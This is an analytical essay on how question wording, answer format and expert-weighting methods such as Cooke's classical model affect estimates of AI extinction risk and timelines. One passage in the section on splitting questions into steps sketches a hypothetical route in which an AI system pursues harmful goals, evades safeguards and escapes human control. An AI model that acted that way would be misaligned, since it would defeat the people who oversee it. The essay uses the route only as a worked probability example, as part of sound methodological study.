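A question's wording and answer format can change a probability estimate by far more than any measured effect of emotion, so an analyst who suspects dread behind a high estimate should check the question first.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The most extreme example comes from surveys of the public. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. They answered in percentages, and their median was 5%, close to the tournament experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed people from the same sample the chances of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median for extinction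 was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The first estimate of extinction risk is 750,000 times the second. The difference in log-odds is 13.6, compared with the shift of 1 used earlier to illustrate shared fear. Nothing people could have learned between the two surveys would justify a change that large.

The Institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the result which of them mattered. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers between 1 and 99. The "1 in X" format doesn't have those limits, and people mostly see it used for lotteries and freak accidents. The examples show how small a chance can be, but they also suggest roughly where a sensible answer lies, and the median ended up just beyond the odds given for a newborn becoming president.

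Research on how people read probabilities suggests that the format alone would not have this large an effect. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), a review, describes experiments in which switching between frequencies and probabilities affected people's decisions much less than whether the forecast matched the decision they had to make. However, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Respondents who made that mistake would have entered a huge X to express a huge risk. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", each with and without the examples. Another group could see only common events, such as rolling a five with a die, to test whether answers move toward the examples people see.

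The median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both surveys, at 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. These are ratios of medians, so individuals may have been less consistent. Still, the graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers but hardly any idea of how large the risks are.

An employee of the Institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the change of format to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the change divided experts' answers by only 1,000, a 3% risk would become about 1 in 33,000. Grace wrote in 2025 that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed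 the effect only once. In November 2025, the Institute said it was building tests of framing into LEAP.

Grace doubts that ESPAI's 5% stands for some minuscule number. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, she argues, not 5. But the college graduates' median was 5% too, and it did not survive the change of format. Perhaps they had no number in mind at all and made one up to suit the question. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes this argument about machine learning researchers, most of whom, it suggests, hold nothing that resembles a probability of AI catastrophe until a survey asks for one. Grace has a better reply to this. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, although they had had more time to compare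 the risk with lightning strikes. (They may also have thought about it more because it worried them.)

Asking for comparisons may help with tiny probabilities. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people tend to treat very small chances as zero until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate them. The Institute planned to ask forecasters whether a risk was higher or lower than that of, for example, a lightning strike. But the comparison itself could lower their answers, as it may have done with the graduates. Stan Pinsent, a commenter, proposed asking first for the order of magnitude (for example, whether the chance lies between 1% and 10% or between 0.1% and 1%) and then for a figure within that range. This method doesn't require forecasters to know how likely a lightning strike is.

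### Variants that AI researchers answered

ESPAI provides direct evidence on AI experts because its organisers gave random groups of respondents different versions of the same question. The 2023 dates mentioned earlier came from 1,714 researchers asked about every task (2047) and 774 asked about every occupation (2116).

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for machines being able to do every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. Grace and colleagues don't know why it was. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople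 and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. A researcher who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations.

The answer format also mattered. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. The other half gave the chance of this happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the format, but the movement between the surveys is still informative because the organisers used both formats in both years.

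Grace and colleagues also derived a date without asking for a forecast. If a researcher has worked in a field for t years and thinks it has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level in that time, the rest will take t(1 − f)/f years at the same pace. For example, if a field covered 40% of the distance in ten years, it has 15 years to go. The median result was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that researchers gave for all tasks and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations. Since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, assuming a constant pace may well overestimate the time left. But each answer covered only the respondent's own area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer.

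The risk questions varied less. Everyone received one of three versions:

| What AI researchers gave a probability for, 2023 | Median | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

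Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't exceed the first. Yet its median is twice as high. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, as the availability heuristic predicts. But the doubling overstates the difference. Many researchers answer exactly 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half answer 10% or more. The shares answering at least 10% differ by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of 1,321 and 661. The 100-year limit lowered that share by six points, which is harder to attribute to chance and is the direction expected if respondents are consistent.

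The answers to ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes are more surprising. Respondents assumed that machines would surpass people at every task, and divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. This assumption should raise the risk, and "extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction. Yet the mean for that outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first question in the table. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so differences between respondents can't explain the gap. Respondents probably gave the extremely bad outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign some to the good ones.

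### What LEAP's panellists were predicting

In November 2025, readers pointed out that the 23% LEAP reported for rapid progress was a predicted share of the panel's votes, not a probability. Murphy and colleagues had also treated the 28% for slow progress as a probability. Before answering, panellists had to read about three and a half pages describing the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect on average is

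0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.225,

or about 23%. Another expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and trusts the panel to agree unanimously on what happened would give almost the same answer. The figure therefore fits quite different beliefs.

The organisers asked in this roundabout way because people will still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the predictions. By early December they had corrected the wording of the report, but they could not correct the answers, and at least one panellist said that he had misread the question as asking for a probability. Also asking for each expert's own probability, even without scoring it, would have shown what they believed.

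Readers also objected to the scenarios. Even "slow progress" included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could unload a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less still had to choose it, and three ambitious descriptions may have made ambitious progress seem normal. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

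The mistake could easily distort estimates of risk too. LEAP's later forecast of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 applies only if progress is rapid, so an overall estimate has to multiply it by the probability of rapid progress. The rapid-progress scenario would add 2.3 percentage points to the total if that probability is 23%, but only 1 point if it is 10%.

### Why 5% and 3% don't conflict

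A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers without asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. In reply to one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and the team sorted these by hand into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

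O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, and criticise ESPAI for asking researchers to estimate its probability. But a researcher can consistently give extinction a 5% chance and name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already here and she is nearly certain it will get worse. If all 4,260 respondents thought like her, the UCL survey would have recorded no concern about extinction, while ESPAI's median would have been 5%. ESPAI's respondents come close to this pattern, since more of them were seriously concerned about false information than about any other scenario. The two samples are also similarly optimistic. In the UCL survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 68% of ESPAI's respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

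The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these make up as much as 8.4% of answers, or somewhat less if some were counted in more than one category. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

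Open questions favour whatever is on people's minds. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a survey that asked Americans and Dutch people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. Closed questions, by contrast, can present people with a possibility they might never have thought of. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in ESPAI for this reason. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey's framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

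Experts' concerns don't always match their severity ratings either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among experts' concerns for the next five years, but twentieth of 24 by severity. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the whole list, which may explain part of the difference.

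### More room for feeling

If an expert has a firm view of a probability, a feeling or an anchor can move her answer only a little. If she has almost no view, it can supply most of the answer. Suppose her answer is a weighted average, in log-odds, of what she believes and what some cue suggests, and that the less certain she is of her belief, the more she relies on the cue. If her belief has a standard deviation of s and the cue one of c, the usual rule for combining two uncertain estimates gives the cue a weight of

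s²/(s² + c²).

Suppose her belief centres on 2% and fear suggests a figure 2 higher in log-odds, with c = 2. If her belief is fairly firm (s = 0.5), fear gets a weight of 6% and she answers 2.2%. If it is very vague (s = 3), fear gets a weight of 69% and she answers 7.5%. These numbers are invented, and we don't know whether AI experts combine beliefs and feelings in this way. But the graduates' answers suggest that members of the public, at least, can be extremely vague about extinction.

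An unstable number also makes it easy to mistake an effect of wording for dread. ESPAI's question about losing control illustrates this, because uncontrollability is one of the defining features of dread risk. An analyst might well attribute the rise in the median from 5% to 10% (0.75 in log-odds) to fear, but it could equally come from naming a specific cause, or partly from chance and round numbers. Organisers could test this by naming a cause in a question that frightens nobody, such as one about delays in building data centres. If the probability rises there too, naming a cause could explain the rise in the risk question without any effect of dread.

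Comparisons between surveys are the most vulnerable to wording and format effects, because the surveys usually differ in both, as well as in their respondents. When two groups answer an identical question, a general effect of its format shifts both groups' answers by about the same amount, so the difference between them changes little. It changes more if one group is more suggestible than the other, as the public may be compared with superforecasters.

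### Splitting the question into steps

A respondent who can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million may estimate a small risk better if it is split into several larger probabilities. The first question could be how likely companies are to build AI that surpasses people this century. The next three, each assuming the previous event happened, could be how likely it is that at least one such system pursues harmful goals, that people fail to stop it, and that the failure ends in extinction. Answers of 80%, 50%, 25% and 20% multiply to a 2% chance of extinction by this route.

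Splitting the question into steps should help against dread if the early steps are less frightening than the whole, and there is more evidence about them. If fear adds 1 to the log-odds of the last step only, 20% becomes 40% and the product rises to 4.0%, compared with 5.3% when the same fear acts on a direct question. But if fear adds 1 at every step, the product is 13%. In this example, splitting the question reduces the distortion only if fear moves each step less than about half as much as it would move a single answer.

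Ordinary errors also multiply. If each of the four answers is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If all four err in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 5.

Long chains can also make a risk look too small. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, their product is 60%, but a cautious respondent who avoids extreme answers and says 85% every time arrives at 20%. Respondents may also forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. If an AI system has already evaded one safeguard, the others are probably weaker than they seemed, so the next one is more likely to fail. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Vasco Grilo, who commented on Morris's post, expected that splitting the question would make estimates of extinction much lower, which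 may be right but would not necessarily make them more accurate.

Conditional questions are also hard to answer, even for experts. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to supply thousands of conditional probabilities about oesophageal cancer. They struggled with the mathematical notation, and when they marked several probabilities on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. They also found it almost impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular combination of features, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands, where they worked. Conditional questions about AI would require experts to picture worlds that have never existed.

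Showing respondents what their answers imply is a more modest use of the same idea. In Pinsent's example, a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics. This implies that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and the forecaster may want to change one of the figures after seeing that. Grilo suggested asking about a series of death tolls between a tenth of humanity and nearly everyone. The XPT counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and he suspected that many forecasters had pictured a disaster that left far more alive.

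Splitting a forecast into steps can at least show where people disagree. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters in the XPT agreed on many of the short-run questions that the organisers had hoped would predict existential risk, but still disagreed strongly about the risk itself. If AI forecasts follow the same pattern, the dispute is mostly about the last steps, where there is the least evidence and dread is likely to be strongest.

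## Does weighting experts by tested calibration help?

Some experts will be poor at putting numbers on what they know, however well organisers word a question. Risk analysts deal with this by testing each expert on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will, and giving more weight to the judgments of experts who do well. The best-known procedure is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study reactor accidents, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Weighting experts this way can reduce the effect of dread on AI surveys only if an expert's errors on ordinary questions resemble her errors on frightening ones.

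### How the classical model sets the weights

A study usually has ten to fifteen seed questions from the experts' own field. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) says that a good seed question draws on the same knowledge and has the same format as the real questions. Experts should be able to form a judgment about the answer but not guess it easily. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, which asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

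The expert replies with three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The values mark off four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures how far her results depart from these shares by calculating

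2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

Here N is the number of seeds, pᵢ is the expected share of true values in interval i, and sᵢ is the actual share. If her probabilities are right, the result roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such discrepancies get by chance. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a discrepancy at least as large.

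Suppose two experts answer ten seeds. For expert A, one true value falls in the lowest interval, four in each of the middle ones and one in the highest. The statistic is

20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89,

which gives a calibration score of about 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds. For expert B, the true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten lie outside his 90% ranges, where he should expect one. His statistic is 15.0 and his calibration score only about 0.002.

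An expert could avoid such misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares her probabilities with a flat distribution over all plausible answers. Suppose these run from 0 to 100, and that A typically answers 20, 50 and 80 while B answers 40, 50 and 60. For each interval, the analyst multiplies its probability by the logarithm of that probability divided by the interval's share of the whole range, then adds up the four results. For A, this gives

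2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.2) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.3) = 0.23.

The same calculation gives 1.15 for B. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 98.9% |
| B | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 1.1% |

B's ranges are a third as wide as A's and his information score is five times hers, but her calibration score is about 460 times his. Differences in calibration nearly always outweigh differences in information. The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. Any cutoff above 0.0018 would exclude B. For the real questions, the analyst then takes the weighted average of the remaining experts'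 probability distributions.

With only ten seed questions, an expert's calibration score depends a lot on luck. Cooke and colleagues point out that the scores of perfectly calibrated experts would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In about a third of pairs of such experts, one would therefore score at least three times as high as the other, although both are equally well calibrated.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether Cooke's score rewards honesty. It does in the long run, but not necessarily on each question. For example, an expert might know the subject so well that all ten true values will fall inside her ranges, five on each side of her medians. Her calibration score would be 0.55. If she deliberately gave absurd answers to two seed questions, one too high and one too low, her tally could become 1, 4, 4, 1, which would raise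 her score to 0.83.

The Brier score, which LEAP uses for its prizes, doesn't have this flaw, but it measures more than calibration. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, imagines two forecasters who each give 1,000 daily chances of rain, from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on days when he gives less than 50% and always rains when he gives more. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets a lower average Brier penalty, 0.08 against 0.17, because he separates wet days from dry ones. The two methods could therefore favour different AI experts.

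### How much weighting improves on equal weights

The evidence comes from engineers, doctors, volcanologists and other professionals rather than AI experts. In most studies nobody ever learns the answers to the real questions, so researchers test the method on the seed questions, whose answers are already known.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, weighting beat equal weights in 32 studies, and the product of calibration and information was on average 3.4 times as high. This test favors weighting because the weights are based on the answers to those questions. They also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Weighting still beat equal weights in 26 of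 the 33 studies, but the product was on average only 1.44 times as high.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the review to 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom failed a standard statistical test of calibration. On new seed questions, weighting experts by calibration outperformed equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, with an average gain of 1.63.

This gain came from narrower ranges. On new seed questions, the weighted combination had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Perfect calibration would average 0.5, so both did well, but weighting did not improve calibration. The weighted combination's information score was about twice as high, which Cooke and colleagues equate roughly with halving the width of the 90% range. If the same held for AI timelines, a 90% range of 2030 to 2090 might shrink from 60 years to 30. That would help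 planners, but it wouldn't correct a forecast that was too early or too late.

Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the combined medians were from the truth. They report a 65% improvement from weighting, but most of it came from combining the experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians. In the salmonella example, the average of the medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to 200. Overall, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.65 times that of the weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight combination. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 gives 1.13, so weighting itself reduced the typical error by about 12%. The analysts apparently measured even this reduction on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights.

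According to Colson and Cooke, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible division of the seeds in 62 older studies and found that weighting did better in 45. The true value was closer to the weighted median in 74% of 75 million individual comparisons, but these reuse the same few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would be. Measured the same way, the average gain was 2.25 in the older studies and only 1.32 in Colson and Cooke's, which were better run but had fewer seeds.

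Clemen found weaker support for weighting. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the answer to the removed question. Weighting beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used the same approach on a larger set of studies. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between weighting and equal weights, but add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures disagree with those from the standard software.

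Colson and Cooke argue that removing one seed at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts get equal weight, so their combined chance of tails is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the record favours the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of tails drops to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Removing any toss shifts the weights against the result they must then predict. In response to Clemen, Cooke split the seeds in half. He used each half to predict the other in 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each, and weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

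The objection to Clemen's method is sound, and the later results are too consistent to be chance. But Cooke invented the model and co-wrote the most favourable reviews, and the gain varies a lot between studies. In one study of surgical procedures, performance weighting scored less than half as well as equal weighting when tested on new seed questions. Hemming and colleagues applied the model to 13 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that it can improve combined judgments but that there is "no a-priori guarantee" that it will.

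### Do experts really differ?

Weighting makes sense only if a good score reflects skill. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had one person's answer to the first seed question, another's to the second, and so on. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance would produce two or three such cases. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

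This is strong evidence that the same people tend to do well from one seed to the next, but a panel normally answers all its seeds in one sitting. If an expert was anxious or tired throughout, the effect would look like a lasting difference in skill in the shuffling test. The test therefore can't separate personal bias from occasion noise that lasts the whole sitting. Cooke and colleagues warn that the results might not extend to the real questions if conditions specific to the seeds caused the differences.

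### Applying the test to AI forecasts

The XPT asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. These 38, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, are the closest thing to a large set of seed questions answered by people who also estimated the long-run risk from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

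In the forecasts mentioned earlier, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result that AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
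| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A simple way to weight the groups is to compare the probabilities they gave to the four results. The experts' probabilities were higher by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, these factors could be multiplied, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results have much the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. If they count as a single observation, the advantage is only about 2.8 to 1.

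The subject of the seed questions matters even more. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, but superforecasters were closer. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Using AI benchmarks as seeds would therefore give experts more weight, while using carbon capture would favour superforecasters. AI experts also gave much higher risks of an AI catastrophe than superforecasters did, so the choice of seeds would partly determine the survey's estimate of that risk. AI seeds are clearly more relevant, but they give more weight to people who expected fast progress, who may still be wrong about how dangerous AI is.

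The Institute also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions predicted people's estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their short-run accuracy would therefore have made little difference to the risk estimates, apart from random changes from relying on fewer people.

A weak relation between forecasting accuracy and risk estimates could still exist. With 169 participants, a correlation of 0.15 could easily go unnoticed, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any true correlation look smaller. A correlation near zero also doesn't mean that the risk estimates are free of dread. If fear raised the estimates of accurate and inaccurate forecasters by the same amount, the correlation would also be zero.

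Another result from the XPT shows why good seed scores can mislead. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the 38 short-run questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Any scoring method that rewards accuracy on such questions would give this rule a high score, although the classical model would need a range as well as a single figure. The rule contains no information about AI, and applied to the rest of the century, it would predict that humanity survives only because it always has.

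### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

A more recent group of forecasters was younger and more worried. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest website recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast AI's progress over the year. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance of this leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

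| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
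| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven results were higher than the median forecast and two were lower. A fair coin would land heads at least five times in seven tosses 23% of the time, so this doesn't prove that forecasters generally underestimate. But it counts against the idea that people who fear AI exaggerate everything about it.

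The revenue question also shows how a badly prepared seed can penalise forecasters unfairly. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, but its OpenAI data dated from August 2024. By the end of the year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that even forecasters who tripled the correct figure would have reached only $19.2 billion, so most of the error was still their own.

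People with short timelines were about as accurate as people with longer ones. Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organisation's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The organisation is known for forecasting a fast and dangerous transition to advanced AI, so people with alarming long-run views can be good at short-run forecasts. However, the rankings cover only the staff who agreed to publish their names with their forecasts.

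LEAP could eventually provide better seed questions, because its panellists are established AI experts who have answered many questions with checkable outcomes. The cautious forecasts discussed earlier, on software tasks and the Millennium Prize Problems, are little help in deciding which panellists deserve more weight, because most of the panel may have made the same mistake.

### Does a good record rule out dread?

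Suppose the evidence supports a 2% risk of extinction from AI, and two experts both do very well on ten seed questions about benchmarks and revenue. One says 2%, but the other's dread adds 1 to her log-odds, so she says 5.3%. None of the seed questions was frightening, so her dread didn't affect her score and the two experts get equal weights. Averaging their log-odds then gives 3.3%, the same as without the test. Weighting, like a larger sample, also can't remove dread that all the experts share.

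The argument for weighting is that experts may bring the same bad habits to the seed questions as to the questions about AI. A person who answers by consulting her feelings may do so on many subjects, and a habitual pessimist's bias should show on any seed question with a good and a bad outcome. Seed questions asked in the same session could also reveal an expert's passing mood, if it affects all her answers, whereas a record from last year could not. If the organisers fix the seed questions and the weighting formula in advance, they also can't later give more weight to the experts whose conclusions they like.

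How much this helps depends on the correlation r between experts' personal biases on the seeds and on the dreaded question. Knowing their biases on the seeds perfectly would remove a fraction r² of the variance in their biases on the dreaded question. If those biases have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, as in the earlier illustrations, this would reduce it to only 0.95 with a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.71 with a correlation of 0.7. No published study appears to have measured this correlation for AI catastrophe. The near-zero correlations in the XPT don't measure it, because they compare people's accuracy with their estimates rather than with the errors in those estimates, which are unknown.

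Weighting can also lose the benefit of averaging. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the weighted combination was the best expert's answer alone. This can work well for an uncertain quantity, because averaging many experts' distributions often produces a very wide one. But a survey that asks for the probability of extinction gets a single number from each expert, so there is no range to narrow and the classical model loses its main advantage. If twenty experts have independent personal biases with a standard deviation of 1, the bias of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If r is 0.3, the bias of a single expert with a perfect record on the seeds would still have a standard deviation of 0.95, more than four times as large.

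Calibration is also hard to test for small probabilities. An analyst could use yes-or-no seed questions instead of ranges, but would need nearly 300 independent events to show that an expert who keeps saying 5.3% should be saying 2%. No AI survey has that many rare events to ask about, and few experts would answer that many questions.

The classical model looks much more promising for timelines than for catastrophe. An expert can give 5%, 50% and 95% values for the year when AI reaches some ability, and organisers can use nearer milestones as seed questions. Even for timelines, the model suits a small panel better than a mass survey. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts in the hope that enough will reply, which is essentially how ESPAI works. Ten seed questions would also require each respondent to give thirty more numbers in a questionnaire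 that now takes 15 minutes.

### Seeds that arouse feeling

Organisers could instead choose seeds that are themselves frightening. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists studies that applied the classical model to terrorism, political violence and the doses at which bioterror agents harm people. On new seeds, Colson and Cooke found a gain of 2.0 over equal weights in the bioterror study and 1.3 in the terrorism study. Weighting can evidently work in such fields, but these results don't show that it reduces the effect of dread, because a toxicologist can answer a technical question about a dose calmly.

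A direct test would pair each frightening seed question with a neutral one of similar difficulty. For example, experts could forecast how many break-ins by AI agents the leading companies will disclose over the next six months, and how many new models those companies will release in the same period. An expert who overestimates both probably expects too much activity of every kind. If she overestimates only the break-ins, dread is a plausible explanation, although she may also have misjudged how willing companies are to disclose them.

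The test needs more seed questions than a normal study. If an analyst divides each error by the standard deviation of the expert's stated uncertainty, he would need about 16 pairs of questions for an 80% chance of detecting that dread shifts one expert's answers by a full standard deviation. Detecting half that shift would take about 63 pairs. Adding experts would help much less than adding questions, because all the experts face the same outcomes. For example, after an unusually bad six months for AI security, even a badly frightened panel would look too calm.

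The 2025 forecasts include a few seed questions of this kind. One set was about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The forecasters did not overestimate these dangers, although dread of AI might be expected to have that effect. If the three events were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance that all would happen, so the underestimate was not a remarkable failure.

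The answers on public concern point the other way. The forecasters overestimated threefold the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem, perhaps because they assumed others shared their worries. Epoch AI instead suspects that many picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%, without thinking hard about the exact figure.

Organisers could also give everyone the same seed question but vary the description. Half the panel, chosen at random, would read a dry definition of a cyberattack, and the other half would also read about a hospital that lost power during one. Any systematic difference between the two halves' estimates would have to come from the description, so organisers could measure its effect before knowing the answer, and more precisely with a larger panel. Once the answer was known, they could see which half had been closer. If the vivid version raised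 estimates and brought them nearer the truth, the experts who read only the dry version had been underestimating the danger.

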